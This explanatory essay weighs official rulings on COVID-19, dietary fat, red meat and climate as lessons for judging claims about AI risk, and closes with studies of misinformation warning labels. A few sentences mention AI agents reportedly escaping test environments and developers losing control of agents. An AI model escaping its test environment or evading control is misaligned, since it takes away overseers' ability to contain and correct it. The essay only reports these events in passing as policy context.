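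Bhattacharya has held Collins's old job as director of the NIH since March 2025, according to AABB's *Bhattacharya to Lead CDC Temporarily After Acting Director's Departure* (2026). In February 2026 the White House chose him to run the CDC temporarily as well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House taps Jay Bhattacharya, CDC critic, to lead agency for now* (2026) noted that the Declaration had rebuked the CDC. His appointments were political decisions, so they don't vindicate the Declaration. They do show that standing is an unreliable test of truth, because if "fringe" means disagreeing with the people who run the health agencies, an election can move someone from the fringe to the centre without any change in the evidence.

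### False claims about vaccines

The list that Facebook extended in February 2021 also included claims that vaccines don't prevent the diseases they are meant to, that catching a disease is safer than getting the vaccine, and that vaccines are toxic or cause autism. These rulings have held up much better than the one about a man-made virus, although Facebook announced them in the same notice, based on the same advice.

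The evidence on vaccines was better. Before regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines, manufacturers had tested them on tens of thousands of people in randomised trials, which could have shown that the vaccines didn't work. Government agencies kept monitoring safety afterwards. Researchers also had decades of studies on whether older vaccines cause autism.

The rulings were still somewhat too broad. Vaccination protected people against severe illness for longer than against infection, so by 2022 it was correct to say that the vaccines often failed to stop people catching COVID-19. "Dangerous" is also a vague word for products with rare but real side effects. AllSides notes that scientists disagreed in good faith about whether healthy people needed boosters. A ruling that the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of death would have been harder to fault than one that treated every criticism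 of them as false.

False vaccine claims probably caused many deaths, though the number is hard to estimate. When California's legislature addressed the problem in 2022, it cited CDC data showing that unvaccinated people were 11 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as fully vaccinated people. Suppose that over some period the disease kills 11 in every 10,000 unvaccinated people and 1 in every 10,000 vaccinated people. If false claims persuade a million people to refuse the vaccine, about 1,000 more of them will die than if they had been vaccinated.

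The figure of a million is hard to estimate, because some people who believed false claims had already decided against the vaccine and others refused it for different reasons. Counting every death among the unvaccinated as a death from misinformation would therefore be a serious exaggeration. The 11-fold gap is also rough, because vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in age, health and caution, and the gap changed with each variant. Still, if false claims changed the minds of only a small share of the people who refused, the deaths across a country the size of the United States would run into the thousands. Those deaths count against the view that officials should have stayed silent about the virus until every expert agreed.

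### California's law against contradicting the consensus

California tried to deal with this harm by regulating doctors, after its legislature found that some licensed health professionals were among the most dangerous spreaders of false vaccine claims. The resulting law, AB 2098, took effect on 1 January 2023. It is the closest thing to a legal test of expert consensus as a standard for misinformation.

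AB 2098 made it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19 as part of treatment or advice, so the state's medical boards could discipline doctors who did. It didn't cover what doctors said on television or online. The law defined misinformation as "false information that is contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the ...", with no comma or "and" before "contrary". Only disinformation required malicious intent or an intent to mislead, so a doctor who gave a patient misinformation in good faith could still break the law.

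Tracy Høeg and four other doctors sued, and a sixth doctor and two organisations sued in a related case. Several of the doctors had told patients about risks of the vaccines or flaws in the research on universal masking. In ACLU of Northern California's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union's two largest Californian branches supported the doctors' motion.

On 25 January 2023 Judge William Shubb sided with the doctors in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Høeg v. Newsom* (2023). A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person can't tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it however they like. Shubb found that "contemporary scientific consensus" had no established meaning in medicine and that the statute didn't supply one. He listed what a doctor would need to know:

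- Who decides whether a consensus exists?
- Whose agreement counts: practising doctors, researchers, professional bodies or health officials?
- Does it have to hold in California, the United States or the whole world?
- How much agreement is enough?
- How recent must it be?
- Where should a doctor look it up?

Courts had been no more consistent. Shubb cited earlier decisions in which judges had relied on professional associations, federal agencies, published studies and California's own public health guidance to determine the scientific consensus.

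The state replied that some things are settled, such as that apples contain sugar and that a virus causes measles. Shubb agreed that nobody disputes these, but AB 2098 applied only to COVID-19. Scientists had studied the disease for three years, and their conclusions about it had changed within months. When Shubb asked the state's lawyer at the hearing what the law would prohibit, the lawyer declined to give specifics.

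A better argument for the state was that the information also had to be false, so a doctor who told the truth was safe. Shubb thought this protection was mostly theoretical, because a medical board that considered a point settled by consensus was unlikely to find it untrue. He was right to worry, because a doctor who told patients in April 2020 that the virus was airborne would have been correct, but under a law like AB 2098 would have had to prove it to a board that probably took its view of the science from WHO and the CDC.

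Shubb issued only a preliminary injunction, which means he found that the doctors were likely to win. He blocked enforcement only against them and the members of the two organisations, and he didn't decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. Four weeks earlier another federal judge in California, Fred Slaughter, had refused to block the same law in McDonald v. Lawson. Slaughter read the law's definition of misinformation as three separate requirements: the information had to be false, contrary to the consensus and contrary to the standard of care. Shubb thought this reading rewrote the law's wording. No higher court decided which judge was right, because California repealed the law in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023.

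Shubb's questions are even harder to answer for AI. Suppose a state made it misconduct for consultants to tell clients anything about catastrophic AI risk that contradicted the scientific consensus. A consultant then told a client that the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 20%. That is four times the median among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 but a little below the median among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026. The consultant could not know whether the estimate was lawful without knowing which group's views the state counted as the consensus.

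A legislature could fix the vagueness by naming a document, such as the UN panel's latest report, and forbidding people to contradict it. But that wouldn't settle the free-speech question Shubb left open, and the UN panel gives no estimate of extinction risk for anyone to contradict. The ruling also doesn't stop a panel from publishing its findings, because fair notice is only needed for rules that carry a penalty.

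### Why some rulings held and others failed

Whether a ruling held up might depend on how old the evidence was, whether the claim was a statement of fact or a forecast, and whether the body making the ruling had a policy to defend.

| Ruling | Evidence when made | Kind of claim | Policy to defend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The virus is not airborne | Three months old, little of it direct | Fact | Advice on handwashing and distance | Wrong; fully corrected after 21 months |
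| Masks don't protect the public | Thin and disputed | Fact | Saving masks for hospitals | CDC changed its advice after about five weeks |
| The virus is not man-made | Key records missing | Fact about the past | None obvious for Facebook | Withdrawn after 15 weeks; origin still open |
| The Great Barrington plan rests on bad premises | No trial of the plan | Mostly forecast and values | Existing restrictions | Probably right, but untested |
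| Vaccines work and are safer than the disease | Large trials; decades of data on autism | Fact | Vaccination campaign | Mostly held up |

None of the three explanations alone accounts for which rulings held. Health agencies had a bigger policy to defend on vaccines than on anything else, yet their vaccine rulings mostly held. The evidence on COVID-19 vaccines was also less than a year old, so the age of the evidence matters less than it seems to. The three rulings that officials or Facebook had to change all concerned facts.

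The vaccine rulings differed from the others because someone had already run a test that could have proved them wrong. Nobody had run such a test for airborne spread when WHO posted its "FACT", and China withheld the records needed to test claims about the virus's origins. Having a policy to defend seems to have affected the wording of officials' claims more than their accuracy. Adams stretched a weak finding because hospitals were short of masks. Five cases are too few to prove any of this, and people remember embarrassing mistakes better than rulings that turned out to be right.

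Claims about what AI can't currently do resemble the ruling on airborne spread because the evidence is new and experts reason from how earlier systems behaved. If an official had said in June 2026 that AI agents do not escape from test environments, the break-ins disclosed in July would have proved the claim false. That correction would have come much faster than WHO's, though, because checking logs can settle such a question in days.

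The question of where the virus came from is like questions that can be answered only from AI companies' records, such as how often a developer has lost control of its agents. In both cases, the party with the most to lose holds the evidence. WHO can only ask China for it, whereas California's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI.

Adams protected the supply of masks by saying that they didn't work, and later had to take it back. A minister who protects a policy of rapid AI growth by saying that there is no risk may have to do the same.

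Among claims about AI, false statements about what surveys of researchers found are most like false vaccine claims, because anyone can check them against existing evidence. But there is no equivalent of the vaccine trials for the risk of extinction from AI. Forecasts of extinction and proposals for a pause are more like the Great Barrington Declaration, because they combine a few solid facts with an untested prediction and a judgement about which losses to accept. An important difference is that a single region could have tried focused protection for a few months while others watched its death rate, but no region could build a superintelligent system as an experiment without exposing the others to the consequences.

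## What happened with official advice on diet and official statements on climate

Health officials had to judge claims about COVID-19 on a few months of evidence. Nutrition researchers have had about half a century to gather evidence, yet US officials have withdrawn some of their firmest dietary advice. Climate scientists' central finding has held up much better, but the US government recently withdrew its official statement that greenhouse gases are dangerous.

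### The advice to eat less fat

In January 1977 Senator George McGovern held a press conference to announce *Dietary Goals for the United States*, a report by the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs. He called it the first comprehensive federal statement on risk factors in the American diet. The report advised all Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, cut saturated fat to about 10%, and limit cholesterol to about 300 milligrams a day. McGovern said that changes in the national diet threatened public health as much as smoking did.

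The evidence against saturated fat was mostly indirect. Saturated fat tends to raise blood cholesterol, and people with high blood cholesterol have more heart disease. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a critical history, traces early support for the advice mainly to one study of 12,763 men in seven countries, which recorded the diets of only about 500 of them. The study was observational. Researchers recorded what people chose to eat and what happened to them, so they couldn't easily separate the effect of fat from other differences between, say, a Finnish logger and a Cretan farmer.

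By 1983, official advice on fat covered 220 million Americans and 56 million Britons, but no trial had tested the advice itself. A few small trials did exist. *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines* (Harcombe, Baker and colleagues, 2015) pooled six of them, with 2,467 men in all, and found no reduction in deaths. Trials that small could easily miss a real benefit, so this is better evidence that officials were overconfident than that they were wrong. One critic quoted in FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'* replied that the relevant question was whether all the evidence up to 2015 supported the advice. That is the right question for someone deciding what to eat, but whether the evidence supported the advice when it was introduced matters more for judging how officials behave when they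 know little.

Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who helped with the Senate report, expected people to say its case was unproven. He answered that nobody had planned the existing diet either, so the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" He could identify no risk in eating less fat. His argument put the burden of proof on anyone who defended the usual diet.

Its weakness is that people who eat less of one thing usually eat more of another. The Senate report advised eating more carbohydrate and less sugar, but food companies and shoppers could follow one part of the advice and ignore the other. Even a professor who thought the 2015 analysis might be misguided told FoodNavigator there was justifiable concern that sugars had replaced saturated fat.

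At a hearing that July, Robert Olson of St Louis University pleaded for more research before the government made public announcements. In footage collected by Retro Report, McGovern replied that senators can't wait, as a scientist can, "until every last shred of evidence is in". Governments do have to buy school lunches and army rations whether or not the research is finished, but McGovern could have given the same advice and told people how uncertain it was. The second edition of *Dietary Goals for the United States* kept the 30% target for fat.

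In 1980 the government issued its first Dietary Guidelines, which told Americans to avoid too much fat and cholesterol. The same year, a board of the National Academy of Sciences published *Toward Healthful Diets*. GAO, Congress's auditor, later recorded that some people criticised the Academy's report for suggesting that changes in diet were not generally of proven benefit. Two years later another Academy committee, studying cancer, recommended eating less fat. An official who wanted to label claims about fat as false would have had to choose between two official sources in 1980, and by 1982 between two committees of the same Academy.

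### A trial with 48,835 women

The Women's Health Initiative finally tested the low-fat diet in a trial of 48,835 American women aged 50 to 79. It randomly assigned 40% of them to a programme that aimed to cut fat to 20% of calories and add more fruit, vegetables and grains. The other 60% received printed dietary advice and otherwise ate as they liked. Because so many women were assigned at random, the two groups should have been similar in wealth, exercise and smoking, so any later difference in health would probably come from the programme.

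The researchers published their main results in February 2006, after following participants for an average of about eight years. The low-fat group had 3% less coronary heart disease, 9% less breast cancer and 8% more colorectal cancer. All three differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This result was disappointing for the advice of 1977, but the women ate more fat than the researchers intended. Fat made up about 24% of their calories after a year and 29% by the sixth year, compared with 37% in the other group. They also cut all kinds of fat, including the vegetable oils that most nutritionists consider good for the heart. So the trial is strong evidence that telling older women to eat less fat does little for their hearts within eight years, but much weaker evidence about saturated fat in particular. A longer follow-up found fewer deaths from breast cancer in the low-fat group.

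Officials had softened the advice on total fat a year before these results, when the 2005 guidelines replaced the 30% ceiling with a range of 20% to 35%.

In 2015, the government's advisory committee stated that cholesterol was no longer "a nutrient of concern for overconsumption", and the new guidelines dropped the limit of 300 milligrams a day. *Understanding the Bigger Picture of Dietary Guidelines*, a textbook chapter, explains that cholesterol in food affects cholesterol in the blood less than scientists had believed. The guidelines still told people to eat as little cholesterol as possible, because many foods that contain it also contain saturated fat. Anyone who followed the rest of the advice would eat only 100 to 300 milligrams a day anyway.

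The practical change was therefore small, but it took 38 years, whereas WHO corrected its statement on airborne COVID-19 in 21 months. If platforms in 1990 had labelled posts that contradicted the federal guidelines, a post saying that most healthy people needn't count the cholesterol in their eggs would probably have been labelled "false" for 25 years, until the government dropped its numerical limit on cholesterol.

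### How a panel rated the evidence on red meat

In October 2019 a medical journal, the Annals of Internal Medicine, published a set of papers on eating meat. An international group called NutriRECS had reviewed the research and asked a panel of 14 people from seven countries, including three members of the public, to vote on what to recommend. Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2019) reported in *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* that eleven voted to suggest that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they do now. The other three favoured a weak recommendation to eat less.

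The panel used GRADE, a method that many medical guideline groups use to rate how certain a body of evidence is. Certainty is rated high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Raters then lower the level if, for example, the studies are biased, imprecise or only indirectly relevant. They can raise it if the effect is very large or if risk rises steadily with the dose. The panel chooses separately between a strong and a weak recommendation, and that choice also depends on how large the benefits are and how much people's preferences vary.

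Observational studies start with a low rating because of confounding, which means that people who eat a food also differ in other ways from people who don't. In one study of Seventh-day Adventists, 7.6% of people who ate meat daily had diabetes, compared with 2.9% of those who ate no animal products. The daily meat-eaters were also much heavier, with an average body mass index of 28.8, compared with 23.6 for the others (above 25 counts as overweight). Nobody can tell from those figures alone how much of the diabetes came from the meat.

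Johnston and colleagues estimated what would happen to 1,000 people who ate three fewer servings of meat a week, assuming the links found in observational studies were causal. They also looked at studies of whole diets that happened to contain less meat.

| Outcome per 1,000 people | Less unprocessed red meat | Less processed meat | Whole diets with less meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cardiovascular disease over 10.8 years | 4 fewer (very low certainty) | 4 fewer (very low) | 6 fewer (very low) |
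| Cases of type 2 diabetes over 10.8 years | 6 fewer (low) | 12 fewer (very low) | 14 fewer (very low) |
| Deaths from cancer over a lifetime | 7 fewer (low) | 8 fewer (low) | 12 fewer (very low) |

The panel reasoned that if meat were causing the harm, studies of meat itself should show larger effects than studies of whole diets, in which meat is only one component. The studies of meat showed smaller effects, so the panel thought meat was unlikely to be the cause. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the same pattern would appear if meat did some harm and the rest of the diet did more. The paper itself accepts that meat might have a very small effect.

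The 12 trials that the panel reviewed added little evidence about red meat. They had enrolled about 54,000 people, but roughly 90% were women in the Women's Health Initiative, which tested a low-fat diet. According to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, the group's own protocol, the women assigned to that diet had cut red meat by only 20%. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which campaigns for plant-based diets, argued by analogy that if smoking slightly less brought slightly better health, nobody would conclude that smokers needn't cut down.

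The panel also openly made a value judgement. Taking the point of view of individuals who enjoy meat, it judged that most would not give up three servings a week for so small and uncertain a benefit. A health minister could weigh the same numbers differently. If the link were causal and every adult in a country with 250 million adults made the change, seven fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 people would mean 1.75 million fewer deaths over their lifetimes.

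### Demands to retract the papers

The opposition started before publication. *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties* (Rubin, 2020) reports that the journal's editor, Christine Laine, received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most of them apparently sent by a bot. Four days before the papers came out, David Katz, who runs the True Health Initiative, and 11 other members of the group asked her to "pre-emptively retract" them. The signatories included the prominent Harvard nutrition researchers Walter Willett and Frank Hu. One signatory had co-written one of the reviews and told Laine that he stood by it but disagreed with the guideline.

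Willett later gave a talk with a slide headed "Disinformation" that named the journal, a New York Times reporter and several scientists connected with the guideline. Katz called the papers "information terrorism" in a newspaper column. The guideline reported its votes, its dissent and the weakness of its evidence, so neither label fits it.

The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *Petition to Halt Misleading Advertising by Annals of Internal Medicine* (2019) asked the FTC to stop the journal's publicity for the papers and order the journal to issue a public retraction. About three weeks after the papers were published, the group asked Philadelphia's district attorney to investigate the journal for reckless endangerment.

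The petition called the journal's press release an advertisement. The FTC could act on Workado's accuracy claim because advertisers need evidence for what they say, but Rubin found it unclear what authority the FTC would have over a medical journal summarising a paper. If the FTC had agreed to act, a consumer regulator would have had to decide how much weight to give an observational study of diet.

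The petition was right on one point, the press release's headline. It read "No need to reduce red or processed meat consumption for good health" and gave no sign that the recommendation was weak or the evidence poor. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes made the same complaint in Scientific American's *So Is It Okay to Eat More Red and Processed Meat?*, and found it astonishing that scientists who criticised weak studies would issue contrary advice on low-certainty evidence. The journal could easily have fixed the headline by adding the word "weak". The UN panel's press release about safeguards "unravelling" was likewise bolder than the findings it announced.

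Each side accused the other of serving industry, and an official who discounted everyone with a commercial connection would have had few experts left. The guideline's lead researcher, Bradley Johnston, had earlier taken money from a food-industry group for a study of sugar guidelines, and the journal later corrected his disclosures to add a university grant. On the other side, the True Health Initiative's partners included Quorn, which sells meat substitutes, and a snack company that advertised Katz's guidance.

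The two camps disagreed mainly about the standard of evidence. Katz objected to GRADE itself, because nobody can assign people to diets for decades or hide from them what they are eating. He and Willett had helped to build a different tool that gives trials less weight. Others thought the field should run better studies instead of lowering its standard. The National Academies committee would judge misinformation by the weight of scientific evidence, but these experts disagreed about how to weigh it. The meat guideline was defensible under GRADE but might well have been misleading under Katz's tool.

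### The guidelines of January 2026

In January 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, released new Dietary Guidelines. The guidelines' upside-down food pyramid gave prominence to steak, butter and full-fat milk. But the text kept the old limit on saturated fat, 10% of calories, as *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, from Harvard's The Nutrition Source, notes.

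Peter Lurie, president of the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, welcomed that limit and the advice on sodium and whole foods. But in *Statement of CSPI President Dr. Peter G. Lurie*, he accused the government's document of spreading "blatant misinformation that 'healthy fats' include butter and beef tallow".

Lurie's charge is well supported on butter, partly by the government's own 10% limit on saturated fat. On a diet of 2,000 calories a day, that limit allows about 22 grams. A tablespoon of butter has about seven grams, so three tablespoons use up nearly the whole allowance before any steak or milk. Trials that control what people eat have also shown repeatedly that butter raises LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, compared with vegetable oils. "Healthy" is a vague word, though, and a little butter does most people no harm.

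The officials also made a doubtful claim about past advice. According to ABC17 News, Marty Makary, commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, told reporters that a "corrupt food pyramid" had demonised saturated fat while ignoring added sugar and refined carbohydrates. Earlier advice did focus heavily on fat, but the 1977 Senate report also recommended that Americans cut their sugar intake by about 40%.

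The secretaries had set aside most of a two-year review by a committee of 20 outside experts, which they accused of ideological bias and conflicts of interest. Lurie says the new guidelines rejected more than half of the committee's recommendations and relied on a separately chosen group, many of whose members had ties to the meat and dairy industries. Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine's *New JAMA Commentary Calls for Evidence-Backed Dietary Guidelines* (2026) describes an article in a leading medical journal that also criticized the guidelines for ignoring the committee's advice. The Physicians Committee petitioned for the guidelines to be withdrawn, and its president, Neal Barnard, blamed a "cholesterol cartel".

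Under a rule that made the federal guidelines the test of truth, posts recommending beef tallow would have become less likely to be labeled misinformation that week, and Lurie's statement could have qualified for a label.

### What 97% of climate papers agree on

The central findings of climate science are much firmer than those of nutrition. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) is the best-known measure of agreement among climate papers. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, read the abstracts of 11,944 papers from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Two people separately rated whether each abstract accepted that humans are causing warming.

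About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on human-caused warming. Of the other 4,014 abstracts, 3,896 accepted it, 78 rejected it and 40 were uncertain. The famous 97% figure is 3,896 divided by 4,014. It describes papers that took a position, so "97% of scientists" is a loose way to put it.

A paper on coral or wind turbines has no reason to restate the cause of warming, so leaving out the majority of papers, which took no position, is less suspicious than it sounds. When the team asked scientists to rate their own papers, only about a third of those papers took no position, and 97% of the rest again attributed warming to humans.

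Critics noticed that just 64 abstracts said outright that humans had caused more than half of the warming, but only nine said that humans had caused less than half. The economist Richard Tol published a detailed critique of the study's methods but accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause. In 2021 Lynas and colleagues checked a random sample of 3,000 more recent papers and found four that were sceptical of a human cause.

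None of this measured how dangerous warming is. In May 2013 a post from Barack Obama's Twitter account announced that 97% of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". "Real" and "man-made" were a fair summary, but the study had not measured agreement about the danger. Many climate scientists would agree that climate change is dangerous, based on other evidence. People stretch surveys of AI researchers in much the same way, using them to support claims the surveys didn't cover.

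The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, reached its view more gradually. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It called a human role in most of the recent warming "likely" in 2001, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it described human influence on warming as unequivocal. Unlike the Senate committee with its 300-milligram figure for cholesterol, the panel had stated its confidence each time, so it could become more certain without retracting anything.

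### How bad climate change could get

Scientists who agree about the cause of warming still argue about the worst cases. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had neglected the possibility of climate change leading to societal collapse or even human extinction. They proposed studying how warming might set off famine, war and disease together, and called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change. They gave no probability for extinction. One definition they suggested for a global catastrophe was the loss of a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply.

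The journal published a reply by Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie titled "Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated". They argued that research already relied too heavily on extreme scenarios, which had become implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Many papers have used an extreme emissions scenario to study crops or sea levels, but far fewer have asked whether governments could keep functioning under the resulting conditions.

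That scenario has caused a long argument of its own. Climate modellers call it RCP8.5, because by 2100 it adds 8.5 watts of heating to every square metre of the planet. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if the world were heading there. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in Nature that the scenario needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They wrote that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5.

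Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of it, and thought it was useful for planning up to about 2050. Both sides could be largely right, since a scenario can match emissions for the first 15 years and still be badly wrong after 90. In 2021 the IPCC came closer to Hausfather and Peters's view, describing the likelihood of such high emissions as low, though it didn't rule them out. Warming could also be worse than expected if the climate is more sensitive to emissions than expected.

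A journalist who wrote in 2015 that business as usual meant 5°C of warming was repeating a phrase from the scientific literature. By 2021, the same claim was a mistake because it left out a condition. Campaigners make the same kind of mistake when they quote the Forecasting Research Institute's 10% without its assumption of rapid AI progress.

The argument over *Climate Endgame* went better than the one about meat. The paper's critics wrote to the journal that published it, which printed their letter and a response, so readers could compare the two. Asking a regulator to make the journal withdraw the paper would have added nothing.

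### The Energy Department's report and the endangerment finding

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This scientific judgement, known as the "endangerment finding", was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions and supported other climate rules.

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen and who were known for criticising mainstream climate projections. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the economic damage might be smaller than people commonly believe and that climate models overestimate warming. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding.

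More than 85 climate scientists responded to the report in early September with a review of over 400 pages. They said the report misrepresented studies, used data selectively, and was unfit to guide policy. Later that month, the National Academies concluded in an assessment that the EPA's 2009 judgement had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

The report was right about some things. The five sceptics who wrote it did not dispute that carbon dioxide causes warming, even though a sympathetic secretary had chosen them. They also criticised the use of RCP8.5, as Hausfather and Peters had done in more careful terms five years earlier. Labelling the whole report "misinformation" would have covered that criticism along with the errors, which is a good reason to answer such a report point by point.

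The EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026. States, cities and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes a motion they filed in July. According to the motion, the Energy Department had since disbanded the group of five, and a federal district court had found that the group violated transparency laws. In its final rule, the EPA said it no longer relied on the group's report, and used a new analysis to argue that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile. Menton, who supports the repeal, considers the five among the top people in the field and the motion a trivial delaying tactic.

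Federal law requires outside advisory groups to be balanced and to work in the open. A judge can use an agency's records to check whether a group met these requirements without deciding how much the planet will warm.

The larger case has moved slowly. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, reported in July that the court had not yet set a timetable for the main arguments, and suspected it was waiting for a new president. Meanwhile, the administration has kept repealing climate rules. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes a further repeal as legal groundwork for the agency to give up climate regulation altogether, if the courts allow it. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, reported in August that a pending case might be delaying the next step.

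The repeals do harm no matter who wins in court. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that repealing the standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion of harm from dirtier air, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

After the presidency changed hands, new officials could withdraw the government's statement even though the science had not reversed between 2009 and 2026 and the National Academies had just confirmed the statement. If Congress had passed a law in 2010 making it an offence to contradict the EPA's position on climate change, the law would have protected the scientific consensus for some years. But since February 2026, it could have been used against the scientists who still say that greenhouse gases endanger health.

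### Why AI risk is harder than either

AI risk has no body of settled evidence like the one at the core of climate science. The idea that carbon dioxide traps heat goes back to nineteenth-century laboratory measurements, and thermometers have recorded the warming since. The nearest equivalent for AI is the broad agreement in the International AI Safety Report that existing systems can't escape human control altogether. But companies replace those systems every few months, so the agreement may not last as long as a single IPCC assessment.

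Counting papers as Cook and colleagues did wouldn't create a consensus either. Most papers on AI take no position on extinction. The papers that do are disproportionately by people who chose the subject because it worries them, so a count would mainly show who writes about it. The surveys partly avoid that problem, but they found no consensus. The argument about AI catastrophe is therefore most like the one over *Climate Endgame*, except that climate researchers already agreed on why the planet is warming.

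AI also has no equivalent of nutrition's trials. Nutrition researchers assigned 48,835 women to two diets and counted heart attacks for eight years, and they still could not settle whether people should eat less red meat. AI researchers can run experiments on parts of the problem, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a weapon, but not on the arrival of superintelligence. Under GRADE's rules, the evidence for a forecast of either extinction or safety would rate as very low at best.

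GRADE's developers list a few situations in which a panel may still make a strong recommendation on evidence rated this poorly, including when an option might cause catastrophic harm. A government could restrict AI on that basis and say openly that the evidence is weak.

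## What warning labels do to belief, sharing and trust

Officials may fear that admitting the evidence is weak will make people stop listening, and may wonder whether calling a claim false changes anyone's mind. Psychologists have run experiments on both concerns, mostly with posts about politics and health.

### Labels on false posts

In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed research on warnings shown with posts and concluded that they generally reduce belief in false posts and sharing of them among supporters of both parties. The size of the effect depends on how a platform uses the labels and what the posts are about.

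Fact-checkers' warning labels can reduce belief in false posts and willingness to share them even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though by less than average. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 Americans judged true and false news posts. Participants were randomly assigned to see warnings on most of the false posts or no warnings at all. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's summary of the research, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), reports that warnings cut belief in the labelled posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the cuts were 12.9% and 16.7%.

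These percentages are relative to the group that saw no warnings. If 30 people in 100 would believe a false headline without a warning, a 27.6% cut leaves about 22 who believe it, and a 12.9% cut leaves about 26.

The researchers suggest that people may heed warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust because sharing a post marked as false could hurt their reputation. They also suggest that some Republicans express distrust of fact-checkers mainly out of loyalty to their party. If so, a poll showing that many people distrust an AI panel might underestimate how many would listen to it.

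Labels don't always work. Bingbing Zhang, of the University of Iowa, tested two kinds of Twitter label on misinformation about immigration and found no direct effect on how credible people found the post or whether they meant to share it. But labels seldom make things worse. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), calls it "fairly rare" for a correction to backfire and make people believe a claim more strongly.

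The label's source may matter too. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared labels from a platform, other users, an AI system and fact-checkers in a study of 2,049 people, and all four reduced trust in false posts. The study did not test labels from a public body. A White House label on a warning about AI might divide people by party much more than a fact-checker's would, especially after the president's "hoax" posts.

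People seem to trust a warning label slightly more when it gives reasons. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, people rated the trustworthiness of Community Notes that explained the problem at 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for expert flags without an explanation.

### What happens to posts without a label

A label on one post can change how people read the next one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues argued in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that a perfectly rational reader may treat a missing label as a sign that a headline is true.

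Suppose a reader thinks a headline is equally likely to be true or false, and believes that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines, never make mistakes and label every false one they find. True headlines are then never labeled, and a false one has a 60% chance of having no label. Seeing no label therefore raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the headline is true from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. If the reader thought that fact-checkers examined only 5% of headlines, the estimate would rise to 51%.

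Pennycook and his colleagues tested warning tags on 5,271 Americans in 2017. Everyone saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false ones carried Facebook's tag, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Participants who saw no tags rated the false headlines' accuracy at 0.220 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who saw tags rated the tagged headlines at 0.187 and the untagged false ones at 0.229. Overall, untagged headlines gained about a third as much credibility as tagged ones lost.

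Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the tag. In a second experiment, which used a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp, 1,568 social media users said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without stamps, they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines had a stamp, they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

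The labels still reduced average sharing of false headlines in that experiment, from 29.8% to about 21%. But if they had covered only a tenth of the false headlines, and the effects on labeled and unlabeled headlines had stayed the same size, average sharing would have risen to about 34%. The effects would probably shrink, since readers who know that labels are rare have less reason to take a missing one as approval. Even so, a public body that labels a handful of posts about AI could make people more likely to share the thousands it never examines.

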